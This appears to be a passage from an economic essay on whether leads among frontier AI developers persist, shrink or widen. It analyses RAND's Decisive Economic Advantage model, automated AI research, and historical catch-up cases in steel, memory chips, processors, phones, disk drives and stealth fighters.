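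Rapid copying also protects leaders. If a newcomer discovers the next paradigm, today's leader can catch up using all the methods that followers use now. Under the delays assumed earlier for leaks and training, the newcomer would lead for about nine months. It would stay ahead longer only if it used that time to raise money and buy compute, or if the old leader hesitated. The release of several reasoning models within months of o1 suggests that large laboratories don't hesitate long once they see a method work.

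Google's experience with chatbots is the best evidence that the trap exists in AI. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and the company had far more money and compute than OpenAI. Yet OpenAI built the first hugely popular chatbot on that design, ChatGPT, in 2022. Google earned most of its revenue from advertising, much of it next to search results, and a program that answered questions directly could have reduced that revenue. The replacement effect would predict that Google would be slower to release such a program, although Google also had reason to worry about the mistakes it would make.

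However, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. The episode therefore shows that the richest company may be slow to act, but it doesn't show that a developer without much compute can take the lead. Google, the earlier leader, has since recovered most of the ground it lost, so its decline looks temporary.

A paradigm that needed much less compute would be a more serious threat to the current leaders, who have committed enormous sums to chips and data centres and so have a strong reason to prefer research that uses them. It would resemble the first phase of a technology as Perez describes it, with low investment costs and knowledge that anyone can get. A shortage of compute has already pushed DeepSeek to invent more efficient methods. But if the new paradigm also improved with scale, the leaders could copy it and run it on more chips than the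 newcomer could afford. The newcomer would have a lasting advantage only if additional compute brought little improvement, or if the leaders' skills and data were useless for the new paradigm.

Demand could also favour newcomers. Some customers want a model they can download, modify and run on their own machines. The leading closed developers have little incentive to offer their best models this way, because they would lose sales of their own services. These customers resemble the neglected ones in Lee and Malerba's demand window. In the six industries Lee and Malerba studied, though, incumbents that faced a large shift in demand tended to share the market with newcomers, while some large technological changes destroyed the old leaders' position. Open-weight developers might therefore win a large share of users and still be months behind on capability.

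Governments have also opened institutional windows, sometimes unintentionally. American export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train large models, but they also reduce the foreign competition Chinese chipmakers face at home. In the short run, the loss of compute probably matters more. If Chinese chips become good enough, the protected market could prove helpful.

Exhaustion itself is perhaps most likely to change who leads by causing an economic downturn. Lee and Malerba describe how a downturn drives weak firms into bankruptcy and frees resources for stronger incumbents and challengers. In memory chips, established producers invested cautiously during downturns, while latecomers kept spending and prepared for the next generation. If AI progress slowed and investors lost patience, developers that depend on outside funding would have to cut back, and chips, data centres and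 experienced researchers would become cheaper. Export controls would keep Chinese companies from buying much of the surplus hardware. Companies with large profits from other businesses would probably benefit most, and one of them, Google, is already among the leaders.

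## How a lead can reinforce itself

A lead in AI can help fund further development, though Google can also draw on profits from its other businesses. Better models attract customers, whose payments buy more compute and whose use of the models provides training data for the next ones. Better models may also help researchers develop their successors faster. If these feedback loops are strong enough, a lead could keep growing after its paradigm has started to mature, when copying would otherwise narrow it.

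### Customers, data and revenue

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning has made users more valuable to developers. People who use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex bring real tasks from their jobs, and the developer could train directly on their feedback. Interconnects calls this the first clear technical area where closed developers can dominate. This advantage matters more as a paradigm matures, because reinforcement learning needs a supply of new and harder problems. Open-weight developers miss much of this material because other companies often host their models and deal with the users.

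Revenue reinforces a lead more slowly. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of 2026, and their models to be affected three to nine months later. The models showed no such effect by December, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than Kimi K3 had been. But a developer that ran short of money this autumn might not fall behind until the middle of 2027.

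So far these loops have been weaker than their advocates might expect. Interconnects itself calls it surprising that closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones by mid-2026, even though their developers have much more compute. This comparison is mostly of benchmark scores, though, and Interconnects describes closed models as more robust than open ones with similar scores.

Google's recovery is further evidence that a developer can fall behind and still catch up. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google went more than seven months without releasing a closed model above its smaller Flash class. Argon then scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model. But Argon was less efficient, producing an average of 62,000 tokens per task compared with GPT-6 Astra's 27,000.

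Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took charge of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that designing its own chips, building data centres and putting models into its own products help Google to compete (羅, 2026, *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*). Few followers could do the same, because a follower that depends on selling AI has to win customers before it can afford the data centres.

### A model of leads that grow

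*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND, combines the three loops in one model. Two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, compete in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do any work a person can. The model measures the final lead in income, so its results don't translate directly into months or test scores.

It tracks three gaps between the blocs: Δx for the quality of their AI, Δz for deployment (how much work AI does in the economy) and Δh for the hardware available to run it. The gaps are differences in logarithms. Zero means the blocs are level, and 1 means the leader has 2.7 times as much. They change each year as follows:

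change in Δx = φ + λx Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

change in Δh = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's temporary head start. Each λ describes what a gap does if left alone. It is negative if the gap fades, for example because rivals copy, and λx is positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research. The leader learns from using AI, at a rate set by β, but only from AI that it has the hardware to run. Better AI also spreads through the economy faster (ρ), unless a hardware shortage holds it back (τ). Finally, the richer bloc buys more hardware (μ). The income gap Δy is

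Δy = α Δκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where Δκ is the gap in other capital per person and α, capital's share of income, is 0.3. If hardware is short, Δh takes the place of Δz.

Once the head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful, the gaps die out only when

λx + λz < 0 and λx λz > β ρ

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. Their product is 0.04, so the lead grows if β and ρ are both slightly above 0.2. A β of 0.2 means a bloc with 2.7 times its rival's deployment improves its relative AI quality by about 22 percent a year. A moderate amount of learning from use can therefore make the lead grow even when copying is fairly fast. If λx is positive, the second condition can't hold, because λz is always negative in the model. The lead then grows no matter how weak the other loops are.

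When hardware is short and investment responds quickly, the lead grows if

β μ > λx (λh + μ)

In this loop, a leader spends its income on hardware, the hardware allows wider use of its AI, and wider use improves the AI. The strength of the loop depends heavily on spending. If λx and λh are both −0.2 and μ is 0.003, a value Sytsma bases on cloud spending in late 2025, β would have to exceed 13 for the loop to protect a lead, but β cannot exceed 1 in the model. If μ is 0.1, the level of a wartime mobilisation, a β just above 0.2 is enough. A shortage of chips can therefore protect a leader that reinvests a very large part of its income, but at 2025 levels of spending it would do so only if technology leads hardly faded at all.

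The speed of investment and the supply of hardware give four cases:

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | The lead grows if better AI and wider use reinforce each other faster than copying erodes them | The lead grows if income buys hardware fast enough |
| Slow investment | The same condition applies, but income gaps open later | The same hardware loop operates, with delays that can also affect stability |

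### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. For example, λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, λz from −0.36 to −0.09, and β and ρ from 0 to 1. An AI worker is between one and 16 times as productive as a human. The 4,000 runs each cover 20 years and differ in how long the head start lasts and how quickly investment responds. The main outcome is whether the leader becomes 100 times as rich as the follower, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

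| Length of head start | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The gaps disappeared in 20 to 24 percent of runs, and the length of the head start had little effect on how often this happened. In the other runs, the lead was growing but had not reached a hundredfold by year 20, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

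It would be a mistake to read these shares as probabilities. Five-eighths of the range for λx lies above zero, and every positive value makes the lead grow. If the draws were spread evenly, about 2,500 runs had a self-reinforcing technology lead and 1,500 did not. Combining those expected numbers with Sytsma's counts gives:

| Technology lead if left alone | Expected runs | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap | Share |
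|---|---|---|---|
| Grows (λx above 0) | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| Fades (λx below 0) | 1,500 | 82 | 5% |

A different range for λx would have produced a very different headline result. In the model, learning from use and reinvested income can create dominance without self-reinforcing research, but rarely within 20 years. Of the 82 such cases, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware. These cases also took longer to reach the hundredfold gap, with a median of about 14.5 years, compared with about 10 when research reinforced itself, according to Sytsma's essay on the model.

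The upper limit for λx comes from estimates by Eth and Davidson (2025) that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma takes a factor of four and a normal rate of 1.4 log units a year, equivalent to software efficiency doubling every six months. He counts half of that progress as relevant to AI quality and assumes that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader:

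0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The model assumes that rivals fail to match a quarter of the speed-up, and people disagree about that share. The calculation gives an amount to add to the technology gap each year, but the model oddly uses it as the rate at which the existing gap grows. Starting from a 10 percent lead, adding 0.5 a year makes the leader's AI about 13 times as good as the follower's after five years and 163 times as good after ten. Using 0.5 as a growth rate makes it about 3.2 times as good after five years and about 1.4 million times as good after ten.

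Other assumptions in the model also favour large gaps. AI is assumed to be a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of human workers never limits the gains from adding more AI. According to an appendix, imperfect substitution would reduce the income gained from wider deployment but would not rule out a growing lead. The model also assumes that AI works reliably and stays under control, and it leaves out alliances and third countries.

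For a maturing paradigm, the model's most important simplification is that its parameters stay the same for 20 years. Exhaustion would presumably reduce β and λx as it set in. In Sytsma's "scaling wall" scenario, the loops are weak and every gap would halve in less than three years if left alone, so the blocs quickly return to parity. But this scenario assumes fast fading from the start, so it can't show whether hitting a wall would cause leads to fade. Sytsma also notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some leads that grow endlessly in the model would instead level off at a very large size.

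### Acting before the gap widens

The simulations also test what a follower can do once the leader is five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower tries to slow the leader's research, learning and hardware growth together, for example through export controls. In "ecosystem containment", it limits where the leader's AI can spread, for example through procurement rules in allied countries.

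| Policy at full strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-reinforcing research | Hundredfold gap avoided, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial fails against self-reinforcing research because even at full strength it lowers λx by only 0.06, for example from 0.3 to 0.24, and the lead keeps growing. Acting earlier raises the success rate in these runs to about 25 percent.

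Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this less clearly in the runs where research is not self-reinforcing. In those runs, full-strength denial worked about equally well from a range of early starting points, but tripling the strength of a policy that began at the fivefold gap raised its success rate from 30 to 93 percent. There were also only about 80 of these runs.

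### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The evidence from Google seems contradictory at first. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it said AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu had called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities.

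Both statements could be accurate. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps people write code, design experiments and analyse results. If programming takes up a fifth of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.2 times as fast, because the other four-fifths take as long as before. Google has also released four Gemini 4 models within a few months, but a company can release models more often without its research progressing any faster.

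The October report deserves more weight because it is a measurement. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. It also reports that DeepMind attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment, so by its account these did more for Argon than automated research. Kavukcuoglu may know about gains since October, but impressions of speed are unreliable. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown itself is out of date.

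Progress at the frontier has probably accelerated. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 159.4 in April 2026 to 174 in November, a rate of about 25 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024. Epoch AI revised some scores upward by two or three points in the meantime, which may account for part of the difference, as may extra compute. But leads among the top laboratories did not lengthen. OpenAI roughly tied Anthropic's November record within eight days.

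### Faster research and an earlier plateau

Automated research can accelerate only if new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its research ability takes k times as much work as the one before. After each doubling, the AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes k/2 times as long. If k is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, the next two take 4.5 and 3.4 months. If k is 3, they take 9 and 13.5 months. As a paradigm runs out of ideas, k rises, so research that accelerates at first can later slow down.

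A follower that takes the same path three months later is always three months behind, but its gap in capability widens while k is below 2 and narrows once k is above 2. A lead can therefore "diverge" in Sytsma's sense while staying the same length in time.

People who expect automation to close leads sooner can point to the limited number of ideas left in a paradigm. Suppose a follower is three months behind, the frontier rises by 14 points a year and the paradigm can add only 28 more points. The leader automates its research and progresses four times as fast. The follower does the same three months later and speeds up just as much.

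| Months after the leader automates | Score gap with automation | Score gap without automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 14 points | 3.5 points |
| 6 (automated leader reaches the plateau) | 14 points | 3.5 points |
| 9 | 0 points | 3.5 points |
| 27 | 0 points | 0 points |

The score gap quadruples for a while and then disappears 18 months earlier than it otherwise would. The follower may not get the full speed-up, because automated researchers need compute both to run and to test their ideas. If the follower only doubles its normal speed, its lag grows to nine months, but it still reaches the plateau in month 15.

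The main argument on the other side is that once the leader reaches the plateau in month 6, it can put all its automated researchers to work on finding the next paradigm, with the most compute for testing candidates. If it succeeds before the follower reaches the plateau, the gap never closes. Three months is a short time to find a new paradigm, but nine is more plausible, so a compute advantage helps the leader both by delaying the follower and by speeding up the leader's own search.

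It is uncertain how good automated researchers would be at that search. Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers are easy to check, and a new paradigm may look unpromising until someone has used a lot of compute on it. Research within an existing paradigm gives quicker feedback because better training methods raise test scores. Automation could therefore exhaust the current paradigm quickly but take much longer to find a replacement.

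The leader's advantage also depends on who can use the automated researchers. A leader that sells its best model also sells research help to its rivals, and a follower without access can use an open-weight model that is about three months behind. A leader that kept its strongest models for its own staff would gain a much larger advantage from the research loop. Sytsma assumes that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, but in that case the share would probably be higher, at least until rivals built similar models.

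## Leads that shrank and leads that widened in other industries

Companies in older industries have also used the profits from one lead to pay for the next, and many lost their lead anyway. The leader changed in steel, memory chips, processors and mobile phones, while the United States stayed ahead in stealth aircraft for decades. Most of these cases are famous. Historians write more about leaders that fell than about leaders that stayed ahead, so followers win more often among famous cases than they do overall.

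Most accounts also measure a lead by share of the world market, which depends on prices, marketing and factory capacity as well as technology. The number of years a follower takes to match a leader's product is closer to the time lag in AI, but this figure is available for only some industries.

### Steel

In the late 1940s the United States made about half of the world's steel, mostly in open-hearth furnaces that took many hours to finish a batch. In 1952 an Austrian company started up the first large basic oxygen furnace, which blew pure oxygen onto molten iron and finished a batch in less than an hour. American steelmakers had recently built a lot of open-hearth capacity and had little reason to scrap it. Japanese firms were building new plants anyway and could license the Austrian process. By 1970 Japan made about four-fifths of its steel in oxygen furnaces, compared with about half in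 the United States.

Britain had lost its lead in steel in much the same way. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) describes how Germany overtook Britain in the second half of the nineteenth century with newer and larger plants. In the 1890s, new British plants were only a quarter to a third the size of German ones. Major new processes are rare in steel, so a follower that had built the best available plant could keep its advantage for years.

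Japan caught up in steel partly because its steelmakers adopted a better process before the leader did, and not only because the industry was old. AI developers are less likely to fall behind by keeping old equipment, because their chips go out of date within a few years and they all have to keep buying new ones.

Lee and Malerba date Korea's challenge to Japan from the 1980s. The Korean company POSCO became the world's largest steelmaker in 1998, but Japan still makes more steel than Korea. Whether Korea took the lead depends on whether one compares companies or countries.

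### Memory chips

Memory chips improved much faster than steel. A new generation of DRAM, the working memory of computers, arrived every three or four years, so by the time a follower had copied the current chip, that chip was often out of date. According to Shin, this happened repeatedly to Japanese firms in the 1970s. When they had nearly matched the American 1K chip, which stored about a thousand bits, the Americans introduced the 4K, and then the 16K.

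In the second half of the 1970s, Japanese firms began to develop two generations of chips at once. They had a 64K chip in 1979, almost as early as the Americans, and they also made the existing 16K chip better and more cheaply. When Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese companies in 1980, the best American company's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese company's. From 1973 to 1978, Japanese firms put 17.8 percent of their sales into capital spending, compared with 12 percent for American firms. The Japanese time lag fell to almost nothing while chips were still improving rapidly, so an exhausted paradigm can't explain it.

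Korea then did the same to Japan. Samsung produced its first commercial 64K chip in 1984, about five years after Japanese companies had developed theirs. It became the first company to mass-produce the 16M chip in 1991 and the largest DRAM maker in 1992. Korean firms could move this fast partly because they bought their tools instead of developing them. In 1989 they imported 97 percent of their equipment and 90 percent of their raw materials.

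Samsung caught up in DRAM partly through luck. In the late 1980s chipmakers had to choose between digging memory cells into the silicon and stacking them on top. Samsung chose stacking, while Toshiba and NEC, the two largest producers, chose digging and later had to switch. A 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan had also set minimum prices for DRAM, which gave Korean firms time to recover their early investments.

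The leader stopped changing after 1993, and Samsung was still the largest memory maker two decades later. Shin attributes this largely to investment. From 1988 to 1991 Samsung invested about $396 million a year in DRAM, 2.8 times the average of its four main Japanese rivals. From 1993 to 2000 it invested about $1.1 billion a year, 4.7 times their average.

Samsung also bought new equipment early, when suppliers gave discounts. Equipment for 12-inch silicon wafers normally cost 1.7 times as much per wafer as equipment for 8-inch wafers and produced 2.3 times as much, so the capital cost per unit of output fell by 26 percent. Samsung paid only 1.3 times as much, so it saved 43 percent. In the previous change of wafer size, the normal saving was 22 percent and Samsung's was 33 percent, so the benefit of moving early grew from 11 to 17 percentage points.

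Samsung's other strength was tacit knowledge, which is know-how that's hard to write down. Toshiba often developed a new generation of flash memory first, but Samsung mass-produced it sooner. Shin finds it hard to say which company led technically, though Samsung clearly led in sales. Employees can still take tacit knowledge to a competitor. In 2001 a senior Samsung engineer moved to Hynix, a struggling Korean rival, and set up a similar production system there, which Shin considers crucial to Hynix's recovery.

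Market shares can also move without any change in technology. Micron's share of the memory market rose from 12.8 percent in 2012 to 21.6 percent in 2013, mainly because it bought a Japanese competitor.

The Chinese company CXMT is a newer test of whether slower progress helps followers. DRAM makers now shrink their circuits by only a nanometre or two per generation, so a follower four years behind is less far behind in density than it would have been in the 1990s. CXMT is also fewer years behind than it was. It started making DDR4 memory in 2019, about six years after Samsung, and began selling DDR5 around the end of 2024, about four years after SK Hynix. Slower scaling probably contributed, but so did state funding, technology from the bankrupt German company Qimonda and, from late 2025, unusually high memory prices.

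The leaders now also compete in high-bandwidth memory, which stacks several DRAM chips for use with AI processors. SK Hynix (the former Hynix) became so good at it that it passed Samsung in DRAM revenue in early 2025, when CXMT had no comparable product on the market. The slower shrinking of DRAM cells helped CXMT in ordinary memory, but it also gave the leaders a reason to invest in something harder to copy.

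### Leading-edge processors

Processors are logic chips, and factories for the most advanced ones have become too expensive for most companies. More than 20 companies made chips at the 130-nanometre generation in the early 2000s. By the 5-nanometre generation in 2020, only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel were still competing to make the most advanced chips. (The names of recent generations no longer match any real length on the chip.) GlobalFoundries had dropped out in 2018 because it didn't expect enough sales to justify the cost. Klepper's theory predicts that the number of companies will fall like this as a technology matures, but having fewer competitors didn't protect the leader from those that remained.

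Intel began selling chips with a new three-dimensional transistor in 2012, and TSMC followed in 2015, so Intel was about three years ahead. Intel planned its 10-nanometre generation for about 2016 but didn't produce it in volume until 2019, and TSMC had been making chips of similar density since 2018. Intel's next generation reached customers in 2023, three years after TSMC began selling roughly comparable chips.

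Intel tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in a single step, using existing printing methods along with new materials. TSMC took smaller steps and then adopted extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print finer patterns. Intel could have adopted them just as early, since the Dutch company ASML sold them to both companies and Intel had helped fund their development. This is the clearest case of a leader stalling near the limit of an old method while a follower got past it with equipment that both could buy.

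Intel's lead in sales shrank much more slowly than its lead in manufacturing. In 2015 Shin described Intel as having led in microprocessors for more than four decades, and Intel kept selling most of the world's PC processors for years after TSMC overtook it in manufacturing.

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC can't buy EUV lithography machines because of export controls. It began volume production at 14 nanometres in 2019, about four years after TSMC's equivalent. TSMC made a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's 2018 phone, and SMIC made one for Huawei's 2023 phone, five years later. By then TSMC was making 3-nanometre chips for Apple. Each new generation was harder for TSMC too, but that didn't shorten SMIC's lag, because SMIC didn't have the machines it needed.

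### Mobile phones

Motorola sold the first handheld mobile phone in 1983 and dominated the market for analogue phones. Nokia passed it in 1998, after digital networks replaced analogue ones. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007. Nokia's share peaked around 2008, when it sold about four in ten of the world's phones. Samsung overtook Nokia in 2012, and Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft in 2013.

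In both cases the leader lost its position when a new technology replaced the old one. Nokia had sold phones with email and web access since the 1990s and knew more than Apple about radios and cheap manufacturing. But buyers started to choose phones for their software and apps, where Nokia's experience helped less.

Samsung didn't have to write that software either, because Google gave away Android, a complete operating system for phones, to any manufacturer that wanted it. Open-weight models may similarly let companies sell AI products without training a model. Which phone maker led in the years after 2012 depends on the measure. Samsung sold the most phones, but Apple made most of the industry's profit, and both depended on technology from other companies.

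### Disk drives and the followers just behind the leader

Data on every firm in an industry can help show how often followers win, which case histories can't do. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) uses such data for hard disk drives, where companies compete to store more data in the same space. It finds that firms trailing the leader innovated more, even after accounting for technological opportunity, limits on financing and the turnover of firms. The effect was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where many newcomers were entering, since rivals then had less reason to react to each other.

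Lerner's result supports the economist Jennifer Reinganum's theory, which builds on the replacement effect. Suppose the next improvement will give its owner 60 percent of the market. A leader that already has 50 percent would gain only 10 points by winning, while a follower with 10 percent would gain 50.

*Differentiation Variation Selection Evolutionary Implications*, a later study covering the industry's whole history, also finds that the leader in one year is less likely to innovate in the next year than the firms right behind it. This may be partly because a leader has usually just released a new product. AI laboratories also take turns leading as they release models, and that alone doesn't show that the followers are trying harder. The same study finds that firms far behind survived longer than they would have in a winner-takes-all race.

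Other disk-drive research finds advantages for leaders. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which covers 1977 to 1997, reports that leadership persisted within mature generations of drives, the opposite of what one would expect if maturity closed gaps. Small firms sold their own innovations when they started a new generation or improved a young one, but licensed them to other firms in mature generations.

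*Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry* (Wu, 2011) compared firms above and below the median capacity from 2005 to 2010. In notebook drives, firms above the median added an average of 76 gigabytes a quarter to their largest drive, while firms below it added 40. In desktop drives, the figures were 124 and 99. Results varied so much from quarter to quarter that neither difference is convincing alone, but the leaders gained more in all seven markets. A firm with larger drives can add more gigabytes while improving by the same percentage, so the laggards may not have fallen further behind in time. The number of firms fell from ten to three over the 2000s, and industry experts told Wu that the firms that left were technological laggards.

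Established makers of hard disk drives adopted new generations of products later than entrants did, though mostly not for lack of skill. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied this delay using data from 1981 to 1998. The established firms had lower costs than the entrants and good reasons to move first, but Igami estimates that reluctance to undercut their existing products explains at least 51 percent of the delay.

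Clayton Christensen's work on the same industry raises doubt about whether a technology is exhausted when progress slows. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I* shows that progress in a component flattened at some firms but not at others. Some companies may have stopped improving a technology because they expected it to mature, while their competitors improved it much further. A laboratory that stops scaling on text too early could make the same mistake and lose its lead to one that continues. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992) finds that newcomers had an advantage in new architectures, or ways of putting the parts together, but not in new components. Reinforcement learning added to existing language models looks more like a new component, which would favour the current leaders.

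A much broader sample also suggests that followers can catch up without the frontier slowing down. *A Statistical Analysis of Corporate Technological Leadership Historically* (Cantwell and Andersen, 1996) studied the American patents of 284 large companies since 1890 and found that followers caught up fastest in fields that were developing especially quickly. The direction of cause is unclear, because followers' own patents also make a field appear to develop faster. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that gaps close mainly when progress runs out.

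### Why stealth fighters were hard to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) makes the strongest case that leads can last even when followers have money and stolen plans. It attributes this to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. Each part can interfere with others, and going from 300 parts to 300,000 multiplies the number of possible pairs by about a million. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

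They argue that copying saves time and money only if the follower already has suitable laboratories, factories and skilled workers, and the leader's know-how spreads easily. Complexity makes both conditions less likely to hold. The Soviet Union obtained details of how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but its machine tools were not precise enough to use them. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy who recruited one would learn only a small part of what the team knew.

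A Soviet physicist published the basic theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Building an aircraft that used it was the difficult part.

Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing two countries that tried to match a rival's weapon. One tried to match Britain's *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, which was faster than any earlier battleship and had far more heavy guns. The other tried to match the American F-22, the first stealth fighter that could fly supersonically without afterburners.

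| | Germany and the *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's product in service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Follower's earlier experience | Slightly more than a decade of building warships | Mostly Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s |
| Access to the leader's knowledge | Limited, and the navy ignored some of it | About 50 terabytes of stolen data and a crashed F-117 stealth aircraft |
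| Growth in military spending | Doubled, 1890–1916 | About tenfold, 1991–2017 |
| Result | Comparable ships within three to five years | J-20 in service in 2017 but still inferior |

German industry could use its existing expertise. Krupp's experience with steel helped it make better armour, and the chemical industry supplied better propellants. The two fleets' gunnery was about equal at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, where 2.45 percent of British shots and 2.3 percent of German shots hit their targets.

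China got much less from copying. The J-20 took about twenty years to develop, as long as the F-22, whereas the imitators Mansfield studied needed about 70 percent of the innovator's time. Gilli and Gilli put the J-20's cost advantage at 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they quote ($100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22) imply 16 to 30 percent. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft from 2010 to 2015, but in 2018 it still had no reliable engine of the type it wanted.

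The difference between the two results may reflect the followers as much as the weapons, because Germany in 1906 was one of the most advanced industrial countries in the world, while China in the 1990s was poor. Gilli and Gilli's best answer to this objection is Japan, which was rich and had worked with American arms makers for decades. Japan based its F-2 fighter on the American F-16, but the F-2 was no better and cost at least twice as much. Their example of Google and Microsoft struggling to match Apple's phones and tablets is less persuasive, because Android phones had been outselling iPhones for years when they wrote.

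The argument was controversial among political scientists. Gilli and Gilli had cited Michael Horowitz for the view that specific technologies are not hard to copy. He and Shahryar Pasandideh both replied, and Gilli and Gilli responded to them (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019, *Correspondence*). Part of the disagreement depends on what counts as catching up. A country can reduce a rival's military advantage with many somewhat worse aircraft, or with missiles that threaten the rival's airfields, without matching the rival's best fighter.

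China's progress since then supports the claim that copying is slow better than the claim that it fails. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) estimates that China may have as many as 300 J-20s, more than the number of F-22s the United States built, though it considers their stealth unproven. (The United States also has hundreds of F-35s.) By the early 2020s, new J-20s were flying with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones, and China had begun to flight-test the more powerful engine it had originally wanted. China has also developed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A. The head of the US Air Force believed its design came from F-35 blueprints, according to EurAsian Times' *"Clear Copy" Of F-35!*

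One of Gilli and Gilli's technical arguments now looks weaker. They took the J-20's canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, as a sign of poor design because canards can make an aircraft easier to detect by radar. Defence Industry Europe's *Chinese criticism of reported F-47 canards highlights wider debate* describes Chinese commentators mocking the United States after reports that its next fighter, the F-47, also has canards.

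Combat evidence is scarce. In May 2025 Pakistan used Chinese-built J-10C fighters against India, and American officials said the jets shot down at least two Indian aircraft, including a French-made Rafale. The Belfer Center's *China's Role in the May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* describes the fighting as a rare glimpse of how Chinese systems might perform against Western ones. The J-10C is not a stealth aircraft, so the result is better evidence about Chinese missiles and radar than about the J-20. But Gilli and Gilli had expected electronics to be among the hardest things for China to copy.

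### Which features AI shares

Leads tended to shrink where followers could buy the equipment, the necessary knowledge was written down, or the leader ran into a limit. They tended to last or grow where capital costs rose, know-how was hard to write down, or a product had many interacting parts. AI has some features of both groups.

| Feature | What happened elsewhere | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasable equipment | Helped Japan in steel and Korea in memory; SMIC lagged without it | Most developers can buy or rent the best chips, but export controls restrict Chinese ones |
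| Written-down knowledge | Helped Samsung in phones through free software | Open-weight developers share a lot, closed ones much less |
| A limit that stops the leader | Helped TSMC pass Intel and may be helping CXMT | No clear overall limit yet |
| Rising capital cost | Left three companies making the most advanced logic chips | Strong and still growing |
| Tacit knowledge | Protected Samsung's production and American jet engines | Important, but employees move often |
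| Many interacting parts | Slowed China's stealth fighters | Moderate: training clusters are complex, but models tolerate small flaws |

The last two features probably protect AI leaders less than makers of fighter aircraft. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists about 200 authors, while thousands of engineers worked on the F-35, so a few people who change jobs can take a much larger share of the know-how with them. A small defect can also ground an aircraft, while a slightly worse training method usually produces a slightly worse model. Details still matter in AI. Khatri and colleagues raised their model's ceiling by 9 points by using more precise arithmetic in one layer, but a follower that misses such a detail can still sell its model.

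AI is also unusual because the product is a computer file. A spy who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it, while one who stole the F-22's plans would still need the factories and skilled workers to build the jet. Even without theft, a follower can train its own model on answers from the leader's model, whereas watching a jet fly teaches an engineer very little about building its engine. But a stolen or copied model wouldn't show the follower how to make the next one, so these routes reduce the current gap more than they speed up the follower's own research.

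Capital costs, by contrast, can widen a lead, because a developer that can't pay for the next generation of training runs will fall behind even if it knows exactly what to do. As with advanced chip factories, rising costs could leave only a few companies at the frontier. Those companies could still overtake one another frequently, as TSMC overtook Intel, because each could afford the necessary equipment.

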